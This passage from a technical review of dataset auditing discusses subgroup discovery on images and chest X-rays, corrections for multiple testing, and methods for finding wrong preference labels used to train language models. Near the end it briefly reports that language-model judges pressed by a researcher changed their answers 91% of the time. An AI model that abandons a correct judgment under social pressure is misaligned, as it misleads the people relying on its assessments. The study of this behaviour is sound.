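Other studies mostly report a simpler figure, the share of a set's ten most typical items that come from a known subgroup. *GH-ESD* explains that they avoid recall because a method may split one known subgroup into two sets or combine two subgroups in one, so recall depends on how the researchers match sets to subgroups. If a method returns bedside films of men and of women as separate sets, Plumb and colleagues' rule combines them, while a rule that allows only one set per subgroup would count half of the films as missed.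 The simpler figure avoids this problem, but ten correct films are little evidence that a method has found the other 90.

*SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extended tests of this kind to medical segmentation, in which a model outlines structures in an image. In tests on four types of controlled failure and two real ones, adapted versions of the methods could identify systematic errors.

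### What people conclude from a group

Even when a method returns a good set of images, the person describing it can draw the wrong conclusion. Johnson and colleagues tested this description step with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. They trained an object detector on COCO photographs without planting any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the four top-ranked sets from Domino and the four from PlaneSpot. They also made four sets of random misclassified images, to imitate an auditor who looks through a model's mistakes. The study is the closest existing comparison between subgroup methods and plain hand review.

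Each student saw 12 sets without knowing where they came from, and three students saw each set. The screen showed up to 20 photographs, with a red border around those in which the model had missed the object. For each set, the student wrote a description of one kind of image on which the model does badly, then marked the photographs that matched it.

This produced 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched the description, then inspected the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136. For each of these, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching photographs with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name alone. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 points.

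| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Matching images per set of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Students matched significantly more images to their descriptions with PlaneSpot or Domino than with random errors, but only Domino produced a significantly higher percentage of correct hypotheses than random errors did. The approximate 95% intervals for the percentage of correct hypotheses are 22% to 48% for random errors, 34% to 64% for PlaneSpot and 60% to 86% for Domino. These intervals are probably too narrow, because three students described each set and their answers are not independent.

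The result is good evidence that Domino helped these students, but it does not show that Domino would help a radiologist. The photographs showed everyday objects, and the students could not search for more examples or compare several sets at once. A specialist doing an error audit can look for patterns across all the mistakes and may know which differences between patients matter.

Sets whose images clearly shared a feature were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. Among hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot, those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all of them. The selection bias in the zebra example would explain this, since a method can produce a set made up entirely of zebras with people by picking out the few such images that the model got wrong.

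The three students also disagreed about what the sets showed. They gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the two methods, and three different ones for 30%. They agreed about one PlaneSpot set, for which all three wrote that the model does badly on images of broccoli on pizza. An auditor should therefore ask several people to describe each set, and test every plausible description.

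### How the choice of new items changes the answer

The result of the check depended on how the researchers chose the photographs. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object first, and the model being tested does better on those. That model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 top-ranked broccoli photographs but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared two samples chosen using CLIP, instead of comparing one such sample with all the photographs of the object.

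They repeated the check in two other ways. First, they compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. Second, they kept that comparison but ranked photographs by how much better they matched the full description than the object's name. With this ranking, a search for "a giraffe with zebras" favours photographs that include zebras over especially clear pictures of giraffes.

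| Way of checking | All hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two samples chosen by CLIP | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compare with all photographs of the object | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Rank by the full description relative to the name | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino led every time, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any single percentage. Another weakness is that the researchers took the matching photographs from the same test images that the methods had searched, so some may have come from the sets that suggested the hypotheses. Any such overlap would make a hypothesis look more correct than it is, especially for rare subgroups.

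The cleanest check is to draw new items at random and label each one for the property. If 5% of items have the property, an auditor must look at about 800 to find 40, which takes 80 minutes at six seconds each. An hour or two is little time to spend on a hypothesis that might lead a hospital to change how it uses a model, but the time adds up if a search returns dozens of groups.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

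Bissoto and colleagues tested subgroup discovery on 223,228 real chest X-rays, which they split into training, validation and test sets. They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, then used a simplified version of Domino to form 15 clusters from the validation X-rays and assign the 22,281 test X-rays to them. This version used embeddings and the classifier's predictions but not the true labels, so the classifier's mistakes on the test X-rays could not influence the clusters. This removes the kind of selection in the zebra example.

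The 15 discovered groups contained between 223 and 4,354 films each. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by recorded fields such as sex, age or type of view. After a correction for multiple tests, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining films in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded groups. The largest gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

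The team's first study of the method lacked group sizes and significance tests, and reviewers of *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) asked for both.

Bissoto and colleagues tried to explain the groups by comparing how often each recorded property occurred inside and outside them. Devices such as tubes or pacemakers and the type of view explained more than sex or race did. Several groups remained partly or wholly unexplained. One had no strong link to any recorded property, yet the classifier found only 22% of the enlarged hearts in it, compared with 47% overall. Two groups of side views had similar metadata, but the classifier's accuracy on them differed by six points.

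The recorded fields also provide a simple test of whether the descriptions explain the classifier's misses, and some explain them poorly. The classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in a group described as heavy men, but 48% among all men and 47% among patients with a body mass index above 40. A second search, which used embeddings from a medical model, produced a group described as older patients. The classifier found 17% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 45% among all patients over 60.

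The study does not report results for heavy men as a combined category, and "older" may mean much older than 60. Still, these figures are a reason to be cautious about its suggestion that hospitals flag such patients for manual reading. The clusters may be real, but their descriptions may leave out whatever makes the classifier fail.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap for the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy (0.76), where they had noticed many pacemakers. They retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, using membership in this cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on films with pacemakers.

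The evaluation used pacemaker annotations for only 200 test films. At that sample size, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 3.2 points, as large as the improvement. Both classifiers were compared on the same films, so the uncertainty in the difference is somewhat smaller than this, but the result needs a larger test.

### Groups based on the model's own predictions

In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier called almost every film positive. Its sensitivity there was 0.98 and its specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly classified, was 0.02. When a classifier calls every film positive, its accuracy equals the share of films that really are positive, which in this group was 61%.

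A search that clusters on predictions can produce such a gap without finding any particular kind of patient. Across the whole test set, sensitivity was 0.47, specificity 0.94 and accuracy 0.87, which implies that about 15% of the films had an enlarged heart. Sorting the films by the classifier's answer alone would give these accuracies:

positive predictions: 0.15 × 0.47 / (0.15 × 0.47 + 0.85 × 0.06) = 0.58

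negative predictions: 0.85 × 0.94 / (0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.53) = 0.91

That is about as wide as the range across the 15 discovered groups. Groups defined by sex or age contain both positive and negative predictions, so their accuracies naturally differ less. The wider range across the discovered groups is therefore weak evidence that the search found important subgroups the metadata missed.

Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the share of patients with the disease affects accuracy, but they reply that the groups also differed on measures that do not depend on this share. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the groups, and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89.

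This answers only part of the objection, because sensitivity still depends on how the search selected the films, even though it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. Any group of positive predictions has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, and a group of negative predictions has the reverse.

AUC is better evidence, because it measures how well the classifier ranks the films within a group. But selecting films with similar scores lowers it too. For example, if a classifier's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exactly match the probability of disease, its AUC is 0.83 on all films but only 0.72 on those with scores above 0.5, even though it fails on no particular kind of patient. In the chest X-ray study, the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other films was the group of positive predictions.

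In their 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst groups widened as they increased the weight on predictions. At first the groups matched known properties about as well as before, but then the match declined. The team chose a weight just before the sharp decline, which is sensible, but the predictions still affect the gap.

In that study, the classifier was 5% accurate on one group of skin lesions. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The group may be a useful collection of false alarms, but the low accuracy does not show that these lesions have anything else in common.

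The method recovered real subgroups in a controlled test. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and hospital tags to chest X-rays, each in 80% of the positive films and 20% of the negative ones. The method separated films with neither mark, either mark or both. These marks were easy to see and strongly affected the classifier, so the test shows the method can work, but not how often it finds subtler differences.

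An auditor can avoid the problem by describing a group without referring to the model's answer. "Films with a pacemaker" is testable because it includes both films that the classifier called positive and films that it called negative. "Films the classifier is confident about" describes the classifier's output rather than the patients, though a hospital could still send those films to a radiologist for a second look.

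### Correcting for many candidates

Searching through many groups creates false alarms even when the description of each one is clear. Suppose an auditor tests 40 unrelated properties that have no effect on a model's errors, and counts a difference as significant if chance would produce one at least as large 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup> = 0.87

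The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It gives strong protection but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead aims to limit the average share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *r* at which

p-value ≤ *q* × *r*/*L*

and reports the first *r* findings, where *q* is the acceptable share. With ten tests and *q* = 0.10, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025 and 0.038 and the others are above 0.2, the procedure reports four findings. Bonferroni at the 5% level has a limit of 0.005 and reports one.

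Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a procedure called JANUS that uses decoys to set the limit. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test items into two halves. In the discovery half, the auditor measures how much the error rate differs between items with and without each property.

To make a decoy, the software takes one property and shuffles its yes and no values among the items. The decoy has the same number of "yes" items as the original but no real connection to the errors, so any difference in its error rate is due to chance. For a threshold τ, the procedure estimates the share of false findings as

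(*L*/*K*) × decoys above τ / real properties above τ

where *L* is the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, suppose 6 properties and 8 decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. About 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 of the six findings would be due to chance, or 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%.

Each property that passes is then checked on the other half of the items, which were not used to choose it. The difference there must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

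### What the decoy tests found

Repantis and colleagues tried the procedure on errors made by Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. In a test they designed, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to the code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed the three-lookup property and five others. Four of those five combined three lookups with other properties, so they are further signs of the same weakness. The fifth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables.

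JANUS confirmed no subgroups in samples from two public tests of language models, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties for high error rates, returned groups from the same samples, including one from LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate. An auditor who made no further check might have reported these groups.

A difference between subgroups can shrink on data that wasn't used to find it. In the discovery half of an earlier analysis of LongBench v2, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others. In the other half, it was only 5 points lower. The true difference may not be zero, but the first estimate was probably far too large.

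The decoys themselves offered no clear advantage over standard statistics. With the same check on the second half, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six properties in the designed test and none in the public ones. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors so that every finding would be false. In the LongBench v2 setup, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of these runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 3.7%.

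Benjamini–Hochberg followed by a check on separate data therefore looks like the better choice for a fixed list of properties. Shuffling is more useful when no simple formula describes the search. An auditor can shuffle the losses among the items, rerun a method such as Spotlight, and repeat this many times to see how large a gap the search finds by chance.

All these corrections make real failures easier to miss. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 10 points in fewer than 4% of runs. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was around 36 points in the two easier setups and 46 points in the LongBench v2 setup. So the lack of findings on the public tests is no evidence that the model does equally well on all kinds of question.

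A larger sample makes a real difference easier to detect, and so does testing fewer properties. If the error rates are 40% and 50%, a standard test of one property chosen in advance needs about 390 items with the property and 390 without it to detect the difference 80% of the time. JANUS could not reach 80% with any number of items, because it requires an observed gap of at least 10 points, and a true gap of exactly 10 points will appear smaller than that about half the time. An auditor should therefore set the minimum well below the smallest gap that would matter to patients or users.

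## Checking preference labels with language models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer someone preferred. Most labels in the earlier examples instead record a fact, such as whether a lung has collapsed. Developers use preference pairs to train language models, either directly or by first training a reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used collection, has 160,800 training pairs. Crowd workers produced them by talking to language models and choosing the better of two replies.

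### What makes a preference label wrong

The simplest fault in a preference label is an accidental mistake. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found an example in a conversation about dating. The user likes the idea of board games and asks for other suggestions. The chosen answer offers to invent a custom game, while the rejected answer suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. The researchers judged the rejected answer clearly better.

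A label can also violate the dataset's instructions. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) explains that workers on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF had to choose the less harmful answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in which a user who has been drinking asks about driving. The label is wrong under the harmlessness rule because the chosen answer suggests trying to drive first as a test, while the rejected one advises taking a bus or an Uber.

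Labels can contradict each other. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. Two users asked for studies on systems for reporting road problems, and both answers cited research that Song and colleagues could not verify. One answer got a 4 and the other a 1. At least one rating is probably wrong, but someone has to check the sources to find out which.

Other labels reflect a difference of taste. When a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, one answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shops and craft beer. Neither choice is an error, so a soft label would describe this ambiguous item better. HH-RLHF's workers also could not mark both answers as bad, so the label means very little when both answers help a user plan a burglary.

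Differences in values can also come from how a dataset combines its scores. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers on four qualities, and a widely used version reduces these scores to one preferred answer. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, choosing one preferred answer means favouring one quality over the other.

Yeh and colleagues classified annotators' disagreements on HH-RLHF pairs by cause. Different thresholds accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29%, subjective questions for 28% and plain mistakes for only 2%. The share of plain mistakes in the whole dataset could be higher, because reviewers tend to agree about them and a sample of disagreements will therefore contain few.

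Software bugs can also produce wrong labels on a large scale. Staff at Argilla, which makes labelling software, were browsing UltraFeedback by hand when they noticed answers with top scores but very negative written critiques. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that correcting the scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

Asking annotators to confirm their own choices is an unreliable check. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and often justified a choice they had not made. They saw only one answer at that point, so showing both again might work better.

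### Judges, reward gaps and votes

The most direct automated check uses a language model as a judge. Yeh and Li gave GPT-4o the prompt and both answers and asked it to score each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the label as wrong if the rejected answer scored higher.

The answers were put in random order because a judge may favour a particular position. Suppose the chosen answer deserves a 6 and the rejected one a 7, but the judge adds two points to whichever comes first. With the chosen answer first, the scores are 8 and 7, and the judge misses the error. With the rejected answer first, they are 6 and 9, and the judge finds it. Random order therefore catches such errors only half the time. Scoring the pair in both orders and averaging gives the chosen answer 7 and the rejected one 8, which reveals the error but takes twice as many calls to the judge.

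A reward model provides a second check, the reward gap:

gap = score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer

Under the usual model of preferences, the gap corresponds to a probability:

P(people prefer the chosen answer) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>)

If a reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 2.7, the gap is −1.5, which implies an 18% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on the dataset under review, averaged their gaps for each pair, and treated the pairs with the lowest averages as wrong, trying cut-offs from 10% to 40% of the data. A fixed percentage flags labels even in a dataset with no errors. The reward models are also trained on the labels they are meant to check, so systematically wrong labels may still produce a clearly positive gap.

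A third check avoids this training step by using six publicly available reward models. The majority rule flags a label when at least four of the models score the rejected answer above the chosen one, and the unanimous rule requires all six to do so.

The auditor can then remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels. If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, removing all 100 pairs discards 40 good ones, while flipping them corrects 60 labels and creates 40 new errors. If fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping adds more errors than it fixes. Flipping also doesn't help when both answers are bad.

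*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated wrong labels concentrated on pairs with an irrelevant feature. Two detection methods caught nearly all of them, but only 18% to 37% of the labels they flagged were wrong, so flipping every flagged label would have made the data worse. A stricter method reversed 27% to 85% of the wrong labels, and at least 98% of the labels it reversed were wrong.

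### What cleaning did for trained models

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers to harmful prompts. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the models' answers. The table gives the average scores for the methods described above. Scores are comparable only within a column.

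| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
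| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on all four datasets, though the gain on UltraFeedback was only 0.14. Several other methods did worse than no cleaning. Removing pairs beat flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons, which include one method that the table leaves out.

GPT-4o also compared answers from the cleaned and uncleaned models. With majority-vote removal, the cleaned model won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons. Counting ties makes the improvement look larger than it is, because two equally good models that tie 30% of the time would each score 65%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels by unanimous vote halved the average reward, yet the resulting model still won or tied 55.5% of comparisons.

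Majority-vote removal also helped with other training methods, raising the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. One exception was a large drop in the HelpSteer2 score, from 6.92 to 4.31, with a method called CPO. Across five base models, removal always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but helped in only five of ten tests on the other two datasets.

If removing labels improves the trained model, that does not prove the labels were wrong. Another of the 13 methods does not use the labels at all and keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, less than 4% of HH-RLHF. It raised the score to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li inspected 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Removing pairs like these may explain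 much of the gain, and it would also explain why flipping labels does worse than removing pairs.

The results for unanimous votes are harder to explain. The majority also rejects every label that all six models reject, so the unanimous rule removes a smaller and presumably more certain set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set lowered the score to 3.27, while removing the larger one raised it to 8.48. Yeh and Li checked the scores with other reward models, but that does not show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. They also had no list of true errors, so they could not measure any method's recall or false alarms.

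Price and computing time are unlikely to determine which check to use. Checking all of HH-RLHF costs about $350 with the GPT-4o judge. On four H200 GPUs, it takes under six hours with voting and under 16 hours with the reward-gap method.

### Finding contradictions between neighbouring pairs

The checks so far examine each pair alone. Song and colleagues instead ask whether similar pairs make a label look less plausible. They compute embeddings of the prompts and find each pair's 15 nearest neighbours. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then sees the pair with both answers in random order, and the software records the probability it gives to the answer people chose. The model sees the pair again after one neighbour and that neighbour's label, which gives

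shift = ln P(label, with neighbour shown) − ln P(label, alone)

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shift is −1.1. The method averages the shifts over the 15 neighbours and compares this average with the same average for the neighbours themselves. A very low score means nearby labels make this one look improbable. A very high score usually means the label looked improbable from the start and the neighbours made it look somewhat less so.

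Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs in HH-RLHF, or 5.3% of the training data. They matched each with the neighbour that had lowered its label's probability most, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether either label was objectively wrong. For the drink-driving pair, which comes from the dataset's test split, the neighbour was a request for help cheating to escape a drink-driving charge, with a refusal labelled as the better response. Gemini marked the drink-driving pair's label as wrong. A reader can see that error without the neighbour, so the comparison mainly helped to flag the pair.

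Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the matched pairs and found 3,873 different records with faulty labels. It identified the flagged record as the faulty one in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% when the starting record was random, so the search roughly doubled the number of faulty labels found per review.

The random sample also gives a rough estimate of recall. At that sample's rate of 14.9%, Gemini would mark about 24,000 HH-RLHF labels as wrong. The 3,873 confirmed records are about 16% of those. In another random sample, of 350 records, the rate was 19.7%, which would make recall lower.

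A model trained on the whole dataset with DPO favoured the chosen answer in only 41% of the confirmed records, compared with 71% of a clean sample. This is good evidence that these labels conflict with the rest of the data, but a label that reflects a minority taste would conflict too. Some conflicts may also come from the instructions, because some HH-RLHF workers were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one.

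### What the 99% figure measures

Song and colleagues report that filters scoring each record alone miss over 99% of one group of contradictions, 968 records at the low end of the neighbour method's own score. A filter based on the probability of the chosen answer missed 965 of them, and one based on the margin between the two answers missed 961.

This result is almost inevitable given how the method selects these records. A record gets a low score when its label looks plausible alone but implausible beside its neighbours. If a label's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shift is −1.1, but a label that starts at 0.1 would have to fall to 0.033 for the same shift. The lowest-scoring records therefore include few whose labels look improbable alone, which are the ones a single-record filter flags.

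A filter that flagged 5.3% of the data at random would miss about 95% of any set of errors. If the two filters flagged a similar share, missing over 99% is worse than chance, as expected when the target set excludes the errors they are good at finding. The result shows that neighbours can reveal some errors that look normal in isolation. It does not show that single-record filters miss 99% of wrong preference labels, or even 99% of the 3,873. Among records with high scores, the chosen answer typically has a probability of about 0.03 on its own, compared with about 0.17 across the dataset, so a single-record filter should find many of them.

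Another comparison in the same study supports this reading. The loss on each record partway through DPO training, also a single-record score, ranked contradictions better than the neighbour score (AUC 0.706 against 0.657). The two methods need similar amounts of computing, but the neighbour method works before training begins.

The results also depend on which model arbitrates. Song and colleagues had three models from different companies review 448 flagged pairs from the test split. Gemini called 38% of them contradictory, Llama 4 Maverick 35% and Claude Opus 4.8 25%. All three agreed on 48% of the pairs. Three models answering independently at those rates would all agree about 33% of the time, so the agreement is weak. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

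Correcting the training data had a small effect. Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which both answers were faulty. Accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, but another run on the corrected data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%. The results were clearer on the test labels that Gemini had reversed. In a test with five runs per dataset, every run on corrected data scored higher on these labels than every run on uncorrected data, by 3.6 percentage points on average. However, Gemini had also chosen the corrections to the training data, so this difference partly measures whether the trained model learned Gemini's judgments.

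### Language models compared with experts

Labels with a more definite answer give a better test of language models as checkers, because experts can often settle whether the model or the label is right. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models, with several prompts each, to check whether texts agreed with their sources in 160 items from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers rechecked the items on which the models disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

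The study found label errors in 6% to 21% of the items. Depending on the dataset, between 28% and 62% of the models' disagreements with the labels were label errors. Among disagreements where the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds were label errors. For training, flipping these high-confidence labels worked better than removing them, whereas Yeh and Li usually found the opposite. The higher precision probably explains the difference. Nobody rechecked the items on which models and labels agreed, so the study could not count the errors that the models missed.

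In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) could count the errors a language model missed because two trained reviewers checked every item. FOLIO contains English sentences translated into formal logic, and 117 of the 275 translations in the part they reviewed were wrong. The model, Gemma 4, passed about half of the translations, and over 97% of those were correct. If it passed 138 of them, it missed at most about four of the 117 errors, a recall of roughly 97%. About four-fifths of the translations it did not pass were wrong.

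That is far better than most of the results for photographs or documents. A translation into logic can be checked step by step, and the model did not have to learn from the faulty labels. If an auditor accepted Gemma's corrections and reviewed the most doubtful items first, 90% of the dataset would be correct after about 20% of the reviews, compared with 76% of the reviews if the auditor went through the original dataset in random order. Both figures assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. On a third dataset, whose translations were all correct, accepting the models' corrections without review introduced errors into up to 5% of the translations.

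Language models do less well when several labels may be valid. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) prompted four models to justify possible labels for Weber-Genzel and colleagues' 500 sentence pairs. The models generated reasons for nearly all three labels per item, while the human annotators had justified 1.76 on average. When the models rated their own reasons one at a time, the average rating was between 0.71 and 0.85 out of 1. The average fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when the models were also shown the competing reasons. An auditor should therefore show the model the alternatives instead of asking whether one label is defensible.

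Language models are also weak on specialist subjects. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models on five datasets from three specialist fields and found that they did worse than human experts. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to compare them with experts on the same kind of item to find out.

### Mistakes shared by the judge and the labels

Like the flagging methods described earlier, a judge misses any error it shares with the labels. If annotators chose longer but less accurate answers and the judge also favours length, it will accept those labels.

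Noisy labels can bias reward models toward longer answers. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the models' scores still rose with the length of the answer (a correlation of 0.39). A reward-gap filter built on such a model would tend to flag pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer. The noise is hard to detect from accuracy, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

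Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If six reward models each wrongly reject 20% of correct labels independently, the chance that at least four reject a given correct label is 1.7%, compared with 20% if they all make the same mistakes. The names of Yeh and Li's six models show that three were built on Gemma 2 and three on Llama 3, so they were less varied than six unrelated models would be. The reward models that scored the final results were also based on Llama 3, so cleaning may have raised those scores partly by bringing the data closer to that family's preferences. UltraFeedback has a similar problem, since GPT-4 produced the scores behind its labels and GPT-4o acted as the judge.

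Disagreement between models and labels is a poor estimate of the error rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback labels. Some of those labels are surely wrong, but other disagreements may reflect taste or the reward model's mistakes. The study's detection method predicted these disagreements somewhat better than it found deliberately flipped labels (AUC of 0.78 against 0.73), so testing a detector against another model's judgments may make it look better than it is.

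The auditor should hide the existing label from a language model judge, as from a human reviewer. Wu asked 13 language models to choose an answer and then pressed them to change it. The median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, people have to review a random sample of the pairs on which the judge and the label agree, just as they would with films that software did not flag.

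## Finding hidden features in language-model training data

A dataset can teach a language model something unwanted even if reviewers would accept every label in it. In Community Alignment, a collection of preference pairs from conversations about values, annotators tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, read examples and concluded that the subject was irrelevant to those prompts. Each rejection was therefore reasonable, but a model trained on all of them might learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

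This can also happen with a property that annotators don't care about. Suppose they judge 10,000 pairs only on accuracy, and in 2,000 of the pairs only one answer has a bulleted list. If the answer with the list is more accurate in 1,300 of these, a reward model that always picks the answer with the list will be right in 65% of them. Lists are then spuriously correlated with accuracy, and a search for wrong labels will find nothing.

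Hidden patterns also matter in texts without preference labels, because a model that learns to imitate the texts picks them up. An auditor can search for these patterns before any model has trained on the data, whereas most methods for clustering images start from a trained classifier's mistakes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A text embedding may have thousands of numbers, and a single one of them usually means nothing to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the embedding as a few active features from a learned set. People can name many of these features, for example "uses emojis". The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

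*a* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

Here *x* is the embedding, *a* is the list of activations, and *W*<sub>enc</sub> and *b*<sub>enc</sub> are weights that the network learns. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from the activations:

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Training brings *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most activations at zero. A version called BatchTopK keeps only the *B* × *K* largest activations in a batch of *B* texts, so each text has *K* active features on average.

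Suppose an embedding is (3, 4) and the network has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the embedding by each direction, giving activations of 3, 4 and 5. With *K* = 1, it keeps only the largest, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Rebuilding it without the third feature would take both of the others. The limit on active features therefore favours directions that can each describe a common kind of text on their own, and people are more likely to recognise what these directions represent.

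The network's features have no names, so another model has to describe them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed a language model ten phrases on which a feature was active and ten on which it was not, and asked what set the first ten apart. If the first ten all mention dogs, the description might be "mentions of dogs".

### From preference pairs to named features

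Movva and colleagues' method identifies what annotators reward by comparing pairs of answers, A and B, to the same prompt. It computes an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each answer and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features from these differences, with an average of four active per pair. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. The researchers found that learning more than 32 features mostly added redundant ones, because two answers to one prompt differ in only a few ways.

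In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the two answers. The third step estimates how each feature affects the choice:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α + β*z* + γℓ)</sup>)

The feature's value is *z*, and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. Annotators often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ a feature such as "gives detailed steps" could seem to be preferred only because answers with it are longer. The researchers convert β to a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. If two answers are equally long, a change of −31 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

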